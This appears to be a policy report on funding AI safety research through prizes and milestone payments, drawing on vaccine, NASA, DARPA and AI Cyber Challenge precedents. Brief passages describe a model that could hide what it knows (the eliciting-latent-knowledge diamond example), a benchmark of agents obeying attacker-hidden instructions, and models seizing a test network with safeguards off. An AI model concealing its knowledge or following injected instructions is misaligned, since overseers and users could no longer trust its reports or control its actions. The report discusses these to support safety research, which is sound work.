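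Grants could also include a delayed reward. Suppose the Alignment Project had kept back a tenth of its £27 million and promised to divide it after five years among the ten projects that other researchers had found most useful. Each winner would get £270,000. With 60 projects, the average reward would be £45,000 per project, about a tenth of a typical grant. The reward would encourage recipients to publish tools and data that others could use, without asking anyone to work unpaid. But it would reward fashionable work along with useful work, and five years may be too long to influence a researcher on a two-year contract.

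The combination most relevant to milestone payments is to buy the test first and offer the prize afterwards. A government could hire several teams to write safety tests and attack one another's, as in HEGEMON, then offer prize money only for passing the tests that survived. This addresses the prize's biggest practical weakness. If no test survived, the government would have spent a few million euros and would know not to announce a €100 million prize. It would have to bar the test writers from the later contest, or at least from milestones based on their own tests. That could exclude strong contestants, because the people best able to write a hard test may also be the ones most likely to pass it.

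## What happened when governments paid for milestones in other fields?

Rehse and Valet cite a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines and DARPA's contest for driverless vehicles as precedents for their programme. They count both as successes. The vaccine commitment involved far more money, and evaluators have studied it closely.

### How the vaccine commitment worked

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies had sold a vaccine since 2000, but poor countries couldn't afford it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy vaccines for these countries. The governments pledged all but $50 million of that, according to the Center for Global Development. Gavi, an alliance that funds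 vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

A manufacturer promised to supply a certain number of doses a year for up to ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. The contract stayed provisional until an independent committee found that the vaccine met a published specification, which covered details such as the strains it protected against. In return, the manufacturer got a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as a temporary top-up to the price. The designers expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a firm that promised 30 million of them got 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

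GSK and Pfizer each signed a contract of this size in March 2010. At $3.50 a dose, the 300 million doses in each contract would bring in $1.05 billion. The top-up added $3.50 per dose for roughly the first 64 million doses, which raised each firm's revenue by about 21%. Most of the revenue therefore came from the ordinary price, which Gavi and the countries paid separately. By March 2015 the scheme had paid out $851 million, and Gavi had provided another $1.18 billion for the vaccine, according to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an official evaluation.

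The table shows all the contracts, as listed in Gavi's *1st supply agreements*.

| Signed | Manufacturer | Doses a year | Price before top-up, when signed | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30m | $3.50 | $225m |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30m | $3.50 | $225m |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18m | $3.50 | $135m |
| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18m | $3.50 | $135m |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24m | $3.40 | $180m |
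| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26m | $3.40 | $195m |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19m | $2.95 | $142.5m |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10m | $2.00 | $75m |

The contracts removed only part of the manufacturers' demand uncertainty. The standard terms guaranteed purchases of 20% of the doses in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. In 2013 Gavi guaranteed Pfizer purchases of 80% of its contracted doses until 2015. Pfizer then cut its price from $3.50 to $3.40, and to $3.30 the following year, including on its earlier contracts. It also got some of its top-up money sooner, so the guarantee may not explain the whole discount. Still, the deal suggests that a firm will give up some revenue to be surer of its sales, and a cash prize for an AI milestone doesn't offer that kind of certainty.

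### Vaccines that were nearly finished

The commitment did not produce a scientific breakthrough. Its designers considered six diseases, including malaria, HIV and tuberculosis. They chose pneumococcal disease because the science was unlikely to fail, so they could quickly test whether a commitment would increase supply.

By 2006 two suitable vaccines were already in late-stage development, one at GSK and one at a company that Pfizer later bought. Both firms had good commercial reasons to finish, since the older vaccine, which covered fewer strains, was earning nearly $2 billion a year, and GSK had already invested in a new factory. Both new vaccines reached the market shortly before the first contracts in 2010, as the companies had expected before the commitment existed. Boston Consulting Group concluded that the scheme had "very little influence" on the speed of research and development.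 Gavi's summary of the final evaluation also reports no evidence that the scheme accelerated new products.

The scheme might have done more for vaccines at an earlier stage of development, but those were slow to arrive too. Some forecasters expected a third manufacturer by 2015 or 2016, but the Serum Institute's vaccine qualified only in 2019, and grants from the Gates Foundation had helped pay for its development. These vaccines are hard to make because the manufacturer has to produce a separate ingredient for each strain and attach it to a carrier protein. Even Merck had to remake its candidate after a failed trial. One Indian company, Panacea Biotec, said the commitment had led it to give its vaccine higher priority, but by 2015 it had completed only the first phase of trials. Boston Consulting Group thinks complex products at an early stage probably need a mix of incentives.

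The commitment did encourage smaller improvements. GSK and Pfizer developed multi-dose vials, which took up less refrigerator space and cost less per dose. These were useful, but they are closer to the patches that Rehse and Valet consider inadequate than to the breakthroughs they want.

### Did the commitment speed up the rollout?

Vaccination spread quickly. Poor countries got the new vaccines about a year after rich ones, compared with nine years for the older pneumococcal vaccine. By 2018, nearly half of children in Gavi's 73 countries had received the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

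That estimate measures the benefit of the vaccines, but some of those children would have received them without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual. They roughly compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, they calculate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

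Comparing two vaccines can't isolate the commitment's effect, because they also differed in other ways. Health organisations had already run campaigns to raise awareness of pneumococcal disease, and the World Health Organization had strongly recommended vaccination. According to Gavi's final evaluation, demand might have been high anyway. There is better evidence that the commitment increased manufacturing capacity. Boston Consulting Group found, mainly from press reports and interviews, that GSK and Pfizer had both expanded capacity to supply poor countries in response to the contracts.

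Kremer and colleagues argue that even a small chance of faster vaccination would justify the commitment, since the vaccine cost only about $83 for each year of healthy life it saved. This argument is reasonable for a vaccine with known benefits, but it is much harder to make for an AI safety milestone because nobody can estimate how much harm passing one would prevent.

### The dispute over price and supply

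In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objects that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK and only 5% to the Serum Institute. MSF argues that the scheme's designers knew too little about production costs, and that the firms might have taken part for less than $3.50 a dose.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the designers had to offer enough to get firms to take part, which can be well above the cost of production. They estimate that $3.50 was better than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk that firms would refuse, though this depends on how else donors would have spent the savings. Rehse and Valet advise setting rewards on the high side for similar reasons. But Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both continued at $2.90. The Serum Institute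 then entered at $2.00, a much larger cut than either firm had made in the previous decade.

The scheme also ran short of vaccine. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed vaccination programmes in 23 countries. It says that forecasts of demand were too low, whereas Gavi's final evaluation calls them too optimistic. Boston Consulting Group more convincingly attributes the shortages to UNICEF, which signed the contracts for Gavi and deliberately ordered less than the forecast to keep money for a third manufacturer. GSK and Pfizer therefore expanded less than they might have, and the third manufacturer arrived years late. An AI programme that saved part of its budget for newcomers could similarly slow the spread of a safety method that already worked.

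In AI safety, as with vaccines for poor countries, developers can't charge for much of the benefit. But AI safety has no equivalent of a vaccine in late-stage trials, or of the medical regulators who could judge whether it worked. The closest parallel would be paying developers to spread a proven safety method more widely.

Governments may prefer easy targets for political reasons. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with nearly finished products have the strongest reason to lobby, and that politicians want results before they leave office. They suggest announcing distant targets together with a few that can be met soon. In AI, the early targets could easily be improvements in factual accuracy that companies were already planning to make.

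### NASA's cargo programme

NASA's commercial cargo programme, which ran from 2006 to 2013, is a closer model for milestone payments because it paid for successive steps towards spacecraft that didn't exist yet. The Market Shaping Accelerator credits these payments with the development of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket.

NASA first chose two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, to develop ways to carry supplies to the International Space Station. Each agreed to a schedule of milestones with a fixed payment for each. Early milestones included design reviews and proof that the company had raised private money, and later ones included demonstration flights. The companies also had to pay a large share of the costs.

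Rocketplane Kistler, one of NASA's first two choices, failed to raise the private money it needed and missed its milestones. Because NASA had paid only for the milestones the company completed, it could end the agreement in 2007 and use the remaining money to bring in Orbital Sciences. SpaceX delivered its first cargo to the International Space Station in 2012, and Orbital followed in 2013.

NASA later estimated that developing Falcon 9 under a conventional contract would have cost several times what SpaceX spent. This is encouraging, but it compares actual spending with a modeled cost. SpaceX may also have saved money through its own methods, such as making many parts itself, and it had announced the rocket before NASA selected the company. NASA also added milestones and money along the way, so the payments were not entirely fixed.

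NASA also planned to be a customer. In 2008, before SpaceX or Orbital had reached the space station, it signed contracts with both for regular cargo flights. The companies could therefore expect income well beyond the milestone payments, and SpaceX could also sell launches to satellite operators.

An AI safety project might need a similar mix of public and private money over several years, and a government could pay for some intermediate steps, such as a working prototype monitor. But NASA could see whether the cargo arrived, and it needed the deliveries. A government that paid for a safer model without intending to use it would give developers much less reason to finish.

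### DARPA's desert races

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest to complete a 142-mile desert course. Nobody won, and the best vehicle travelled less than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in 2005 on a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours.

The extra $1 million probably explains little of this improvement. The teams had another year and a half, and they had learned what went wrong in the first race. They could also build on earlier publicly funded research. DARPA had funded work on driverless vehicles since the 1980s, and in 1995 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had crossed the United States in a van that did most of its own steering. The contest added a deadline, a public test and a reason for new teams to enter.

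The DARPA prize also brought together people who later helped build the industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson, from Carnegie Mellon, went on to work on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Google might have hired them or started the project without the races. It's therefore unclear how much of the industry the prize created, but $2 million was little to pay even if its contribution was modest.

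AI safety resembles driverless vehicles in 2004 in that nobody knows which method will work, and every team could learn from a public failure. But the desert race was much easier to judge, because any vehicle that crossed the finish line had driven the course, while a safety test covers only a sample of the situations a model could face.

DARPA's desert course had no traffic or pedestrians. The agency added traffic in a 2007 race through a mock city, but companies took many more years to offer driverless rides. A safety prize might similarly be useful as an early step, as long as the government didn't treat a pass as proof that a model was ready for general use.

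### Fusion and quantum computing

The US Department of Energy has since adapted NASA's approach to fund fusion power. In 2023 it chose eight companies to work towards designs for pilot power plants. Each company negotiates its own milestones and gets paid after reviewers confirm that it has met them. The companies can also use a passed milestone to persuade private investors that their technology is progressing. None of them has built a commercial plant, so it is too early to judge whether the programme has brought fusion power closer.

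In September 2026 the department announced a similar competition for quantum computers. It plans to offer up to $215 million in total to domestic firms that reach milestones towards the first fault-tolerant, scientifically useful machine (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). A fault-tolerant computer keeps working correctly when some of its parts make errors.

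Both schemes show that a government is willing to use milestone payments while basic technical problems remain. But investors already expect to make money from fusion plants and quantum computers, so a modest public payment may help attract much larger private investment. Safety research that mostly protects outsiders has no comparable market and would need more public money for each milestone.

### How often do prizes work?

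Economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. They found that prizes attracted more entrants and improved the quality of patents, and that medals had more influence than cash. Prizes can look more effective than they are if organisers offer them in fields that are already advancing quickly. The society partly avoided this problem by rotating some prizes among types of machinery on a fixed schedule, and the effect on patents was especially clear for these prizes.

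This is better evidence than a list of successful contests, but it concerns farm machinery, which judges could watch at work and farmers could buy. AI companies might also value a respected award if it reassured customers, but a medal is unlikely to persuade a company to spend tens of millions of euros on research its customers would never notice.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 inducement prizes. Sponsors had awarded 12 in full and one in part, two had closed without a winner, and three were still running. The median time to an award was three years. Cuéllar and colleagues take these results as evidence of high success rates, and plan to offer prizes of at least $1 million each for 18 goals of their own, including a practical procedure for auditing AI systems.

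The list is a poor guide to how often prizes succeed. The US government alone has supported more than 1,300 prizes, while 15 of the 18 on the list come from one organisation, XPRIZE. Another entry, Kaggle, is a website that has hosted hundreds of contests. The three-year median also leaves out three prizes that ended without a full winner, after 5, 7 and 11 years. Including them raises the median to four years.

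Famous examples can make prizes look far more successful than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 prizes succeed. If writers remember 15 of the successes and 5 of the failures, their list will show a success rate of 75% instead of 20%. Contests that pay the best entry by a deadline also nearly always have a winner, even if nobody has made much progress. A fairer study would start with every prize that a funder announced in a given period and compare progress on those goals with progress on similar goals that had no prize.

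### Prizes that failed or ended in dispute

In 2006 XPRIZE offered the Archon prize for fast, cheap and accurate sequencing of human genomes. It cancelled the contest in 2013, with the prize unclaimed, because companies were already making sequencing much faster and cheaper without it. The sponsor kept its money, but with a slightly easier target it could have paid for progress that was happening anyway. A government could make the same mistake by offering a prize for factual accuracy in AI.

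The Google Lunar XPRIZE failed for a different reason. It offered money to private teams that landed a vehicle on the Moon, and closed in 2018 after 11 years because no team had succeeded. One finalist, the Israeli team SpaceIL, attempted a landing the following year and crashed. The teams had to raise money for expensive spacecraft long before they could win anything. The contest may still have helped some of them develop useful technology, but it shows that a prize can attract serious effort while leaving contestants to bear the whole cost of failure.

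Even a contestant who succeeds may struggle to collect the prize. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. John Harrison, a clockmaker, built a timekeeper that performed well on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62. The officials in charge asked for another voyage, then offered him half the reward if he explained how the device worked. Harrison got most of the remaining money only in 1773, at age 80, after Parliament intervened.

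The officials' concern was reasonable, because a timekeeper that only one man could make would have been of little use to the navy. But they should have written into the rules, before he started, that others had to be able to make it. A government offering a prize for an AI safety method would also want other developers to be able to use it. If it required the method to be reproducible only after someone had won, it could leave the winner in Harrison's position.

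## What have prizes for AI safety and security produced so far?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025) is the closest public precedent for an AI safety prize. It paid teams to build AI systems that find and fix security flaws in open-source software, including code that hospitals, banks and utilities depend on. The challenge did not make AI models themselves safer, but it shows how a government can run a staged competition while the underlying technology changes every few months.

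DARPA had held an earlier contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won the later contest, describes how programs in the earlier one found, exploited and patched flaws on their own, but in simplified software made for the contest. The developers of the winning system, Mayhem, received $2 million. According to CSET, they later won far larger government contracts, worth $8 million to prepare Mayhem for production and $45 million to deploy it across Defense Department networks.

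### How the money was divided

Teams could enter the AI Cyber Challenge through an open track or a small-business track, which also required a technical paper. Seven small firms received $1 million each to take part. That was push funding, and the rest was prize money:

| Stage | Who was paid | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business track | Seven firms, $1m each | $7m |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | The top seven teams, $2m each | $14m |
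| Final, August 2025 | $4m, $3m and $1.5m for the top three | $8.5m |

About 70% of the $29.5 million therefore reached teams before the final. This eased the cash shortage that defeated some of the Moon-landing teams, because every finalist had $2 million and a year to improve its system. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models, or $50,000 per finalist, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

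Teams had to agree to release their systems as open-source software before they could accept a prize and enter the final, as DARPA (2024) announced at the semifinal.

### How the final was scored

The organisers copied real software projects and planted new flaws in them, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The seven finalists' systems then worked for about 143 hours without human help. The fullest account, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gives the points available for each kind of result:

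- up to 2 for proving a flaw with an input that makes the program crash or misbehave;
- up to 6 for a patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working;
- up to 1 for judging correctly whether another tool's warning was real;
- between −7 and 7 for grouping the findings about one flaw, depending on whether the grouping was right.

For most results, a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. The organisers also penalised wrong submissions by multiplying a team's score on each project by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* was the share of its submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

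This seemingly mild penalty decided who came second. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the deduction, but lost 16.3 of them and finished 8.7 behind. The difference in prize money was $1.5 million.

The organisers also used the semifinal to find mistakes in their own rules. In 2024 a team could earn points for a patch only if it had proved the flaw itself, which hurt teams that were better at repairing than at searching. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from every team. They also held three unscored practice rounds, which gave everyone a chance to find faults before prize money depended on the result. An AI safety contest could copy both the shared testing and the practice rounds fairly easily.

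### Why some reports say 86% and others 77%

The finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first said it had planted 70, then corrected the number to 63. News stories from the day of the announcement and some later DARPA material still use 70.

| | Semifinal | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws planted | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
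| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

Teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. DARPA's corrected page introduces a new error by giving 68% as the share of identified flaws that teams patched.

The improvement since the semifinal is large, but the two tests used different projects, rules and budgets. The commercial models inside the systems had also improved, so the gain can't all be attributed to the prize.

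Because the projects were real, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 such flaws and 11 patches, all 11 for software written in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of them patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that security engineers reproduced 27 candidate issues, but that some didn't matter for security. For example, one project's software is expected to raise errors when it reads a faulty document, so its maintainers don't treat those errors as flaws. I trust the lower counts more as a measure of useful discoveries.

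The other widely quoted figure, about $152 per task, is the cost of one successful proof, patch, assessment or grouping, as Carney defines it in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models during the final, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. With 63 planted flaws, the count can only be that high if it includes repeats, and one team's faulty system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years that teams spent building their systems.

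### What the scoreboard measured

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how stable their systems were. One project, the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered.

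The researchers also tried simpler tools on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing, which runs a program on altered inputs until it fails, found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, patched 33 when given the inputs that caused the crashes. The researchers conclude that a system that applied such standard tools reliably would have finished in the top three. Between them, though, the finalists correctly patched 16 flaws that the simpler patching tools did not fix. Most of the researchers belonged to finalist teams or to the company that organised the contest, though their conclusion does not favour either group.

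The most worrying result for a safety prize is that human experts rejected 20 of 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic test. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Software has unusually good automatic tests, so a funder that relied on automatic tests of a model's behaviour should expect them to be at least as unreliable.

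### What people used afterwards

All seven teams released their systems, as they had promised. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code more than six months after the final and found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". They depended on a cloud set-up that the organisers had since shut down, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. A few teams had made versions that run on a single computer, including one from Trail of Bits for laptops, but the prize rules hadn't required this.

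Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a shared platform to fix this. They moved the winning system onto it and found 10 new flaws in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts the platform and FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36.

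DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, also set aside $1.4 million to get the technology into real infrastructure. This part of the programme was most like a milestone scheme. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) describes payments in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 per team. Cybersecurity Dive reports that teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, by the time the scheme ended in March 2026. They had collected $830,000, and the government kept the remaining $570,000.

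Those projects matter to infrastructure, but few infrastructure operators adopted the systems themselves. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators. Some operators didn't see how the tools would fit their equipment, and others couldn't get permission to use them. Trail of Bits, working with the US health department, had more success with medical devices but had to build a new system for that work.

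### Have general-purpose models overtaken the winners?

Newer general-purpose models have probably surpassed the prize systems in raw ability, at least as those systems stood in August 2025. The prize systems ran on commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two general-purpose OpenAI models had taken control of a hardened test network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The models had to devise new techniques to do so. The UK AI Security Institute ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off and no human defenders watching the network.

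Breaking into a network is a different task from finding and patching flaws in source code, so this isn't a direct comparison. OpenAI has also released a model for finding and patching flaws, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). A fair comparison would give a current general-purpose agent and an updated finalist system the same unseen flaws and the same budget, and have experts check the patches.

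The finalists argue that their tools are much cheaper to run. They have an interest in saying so, and prices change quickly, but their systems can switch to a better model when one appears. The finalists contribute the software around the model, which confirms that a flaw is real and tests the repair. This software may stay useful for some time, because maintainers already receive more unconfirmed AI-written reports than they can read.

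### Smaller public prizes

Three other public contests dealt with risks from AI or from the data it uses.

In 2022 the American and British governments launched joint challenges on privacy-enhancing technologies, with prizes totalling about $1.6 million. Teams had to train models on data held by several organisations without revealing the data, either to detect financial crime or to forecast the spread of a pandemic. They submitted a written design, then built it, and red teams tried to extract private information from the systems. The American winners in 2023 included teams from Rutgers and Carnegie Mellon. The two governments later published a series of articles on the lessons, which are useful, but a bank or health service adopting a winning system would be a much stronger result.

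The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offered far less, $35,000, for ways to protect people from cloned voices. In April 2024 it split the money among three winners: a detector from the company OmniSpeech, a microphone-based method from Arizona State University for showing that a live human is speaking, and DeFake, from Washington University in St. Louis, which adds small distortions to a recording to make the voice harder to clone. DeFake's inventor had presented a closely related tool at a conference in November 2023, the month the FTC announced the contest, so the prize publicized the idea but can't have prompted the original research.

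Singapore's Trusted Media Challenge, which opened in 2021, offered up to S$700,000 for software that detects fake videos and attracted about 470 teams. The winner, Wang Weimin, who worked at TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, received S$100,000 and a S$300,000 start-up grant. ByteDance said it planned to build his model into its products. The organisers also released almost 7,000 real and fake videos for other researchers. But detectors tend to do worse on fakes made by methods they haven't seen, and video generators have changed enormously since then, so a high score in that contest is little evidence that a detector would catch today's fakes.

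### Private prizes for alignment

Private funders have come closer to the problem that ZEW's programme is meant to solve. Their contests were small.

| Contest | Offered | Paid | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | $5,000–50,000 per proposal | $274,000 | 197 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 | $55,000 | Fewer than 100 |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Nearly 100 |

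The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, ran the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. Suppose a model guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief covers the camera with a photograph of the diamond, the model can predict the image correctly even though the diamond is gone. The Center asked entrants for a training method that would make the model say truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

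Entrants could submit proposals without running any experiments. The centre's researchers looked for a case in which each proposal would fail, and they rewarded ideas that forced them to think of a new case. They gave 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody solved the problem. To test methods of this kind, other researchers have since built models whose hidden knowledge they already know, but they were responding at least as much to the centre's original report as to the contest.

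The Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, models had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking, and larger models were more easily misled by the bet's outcome. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 but did not award the larger prizes, including one of $100,000, because no entry met the standard for them. Google researchers soon tested bigger models on the 11 tasks and found that performance kept declining on only four, while on six it fell and then recovered. The contest produced a good set of tests, but the later results showed that trends on them can reverse as models get larger.

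SafeBench, run by the Center for AI Safety with money from Schmidt Sciences, awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for new safety benchmarks. Two of the top winners became widely used: Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its data. The American and British AI safety institutes were already using Cybench in November 2024, five months before the awards. SafeBench may have encouraged some teams to write benchmarks, but in Cybench's case it mostly recognised one that had already succeeded.

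A fourth contest never paid anyone. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI risk. FTX went bankrupt two months later, which ended the contest. No prize money was held in escrow for entrants who had already started work.

### What would have happened without the prizes?

None of these contests produced a breakthrough in alignment, and most weren't meant to. They were better at attracting people and producing things that other researchers could use. Kathleen Fisher, a DARPA office director, says that many competitors began the AI Cyber Challenge doubting that language models would help much, and finished it convinced that they did. Researchers have also used the software flaws from the contest as a test set. *Prism* (2026), a later repair system, fixed 77 of 92, and *PatchIsland*,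 part of the winning entry, fixed 84 of 92 in its developers' own tests. In the final, PatchIsland fixed 31 of 43.

Some of this would have happened without the prizes. Google and Microsoft were already building their own AI bug-finders in 2025, as The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) noted. In March 2026, a group of technology companies gave $12.5 million in ordinary grants for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). Many competitors were already established experts, and one of Theori's researchers had been on the team that won the Cyber Grand Challenge.

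Researchers could still measure part of the prize's effect. They could run the 2024 semifinal systems with 2025 models, which would show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from the teams' own work. They could also compare progress in C and Java, the languages the contest covered, with progress in languages it left out. If AI tools improved as quickly in the other languages, the prize probably added little. Comparing teams just above and just below the semifinal cutoff would be harder, because only seven teams won.

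For the alignment contests, a funder could ask entrants what work they had begun before the announcement, then spend several years tracking the careers of winners and of similar researchers who didn't enter. This would cost little compared with the prizes, but the funder has to plan it before the contest opens. The AI Cyber Challenge collected data mainly to monitor the systems and award points, and Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell from that data why a system had failed.

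## Could these payments redirect the largest AI companies?

SafeBench's eight awards totaled $250,000, about what Anthropic took in every two minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's was about $10 billion, or $109 million a day, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the last two columns below are only roughly comparable.

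| Reward | Sum | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, all awards | $250,000 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| AI Grand Challenges bill, minimum award | $1m | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
| A $20m prize | $20m | 2.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| AI Cyber Challenge, entry payments and prizes | $29.5m | 3.8 hours | 6.5 hours |
| A $1bn prize | $1bn | 5.4 days | 9.2 days |
| Pneumococcal vaccine commitment | $1.5bn | 8.1 days | 13.8 days |

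These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 billion in about seven days.

Comparing a prize with revenue understates the prize, because a company has to spend money to serve its customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at about 15%, though without the adjustments the company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. At the adjusted margin, Anthropic needs about 36 days of sales to make $1 billion in profit and 17 hours to make $20 million, so the larger amount would be noticeable as a prize but the smaller would not.

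### What a lab gives up to compete

A leading lab can afford safety research without a prize. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the filing quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For such a lab, the money matters less than what its researchers and computing power (compute) could have produced instead.

Suppose a safety project costs a lab $50 million in salaries and compute and has a 50% chance of winning a prize. A $100 million prize would cover those costs on average. But if the same team could instead build a product that earned $300 million after costs, the prize would have to be $700 million for the lab to do equally well on average.

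In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a study of this competition for resources, the economist Li Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, customers and internal use. The company also told investors that demand for compute had historically exceeded supply. It can buy more at short notice, as it did in the third quarter, when it secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term deals. These cost much more than its long-term deals, and Asianet Newsable reports that they were a main cause of the operating loss.

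Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. At that rate, one percent of a year's spending would be about $400 million. An even chance of winning $1 billion is worth $500 million on average, which would cover that amount and leave $100 million for staff. A $20 million prize would cover less than five hours of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure.

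Small prizes could still affect close decisions. If a safety project is worth $5 million less to a lab than its next-best option, an even chance of winning $20 million is enough to change the choice. The gap is more likely to be this small for a project that needs a few researchers and little compute than for one that requires training a large model.

The effect also depends on where a lab gets the extra compute. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research slows the lab down and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers doesn't change when the lab develops new capabilities. In Gan's main scenario, customers can lose the equivalent of about 2.1 months of normal service during 18 months of rapid AI progress. Spending the freed compute on safety, with more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%.

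At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 2.1 months of revenue is about $12 billion. Revenue only roughly approximates the value of services in the model, and the 75% is an assumption, but the comparison suggests that a $1 billion prize would cover only a small part of the cost of a shift that large at one company.

### Prestige, access and the right to sell

Delaney argues that fanfare can bring out much more effort than cash alone. He suggests backing from famous people, with a billion-dollar "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award" as a playful example. A respected prize could help a lab recruit researchers, who may care about recognition more than their employer cares about the money. But a lab that wants good publicity can also get it by publishing its own safety work, without risking losing a contest in public.

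A government could also offer access to resources such as secure test sites or public data. Test sites would mainly help with safety. Health records might be more attractive to a lab, but they could also make its models more capable and would raise privacy problems.

Procurement rights could be worth more than either. Suppose European governments planned to spend €3 billion a year on AI services and accepted only models that had passed a safety milestone. A lab that expected to win a third of this spending at a 15% profit margin could earn €150 million a year, or €750 million over five years. Governments would already have planned this spending, though they might pay higher prices if few models qualified. They should give the right to every model that passes, because giving it only to the first would create a monopoly.

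Procurement also gives a lab a reason to keep its model safe after winning. The lab could lose the contracts if a later version failed the test, but it would keep a cash prize.

### Who could do the work instead?

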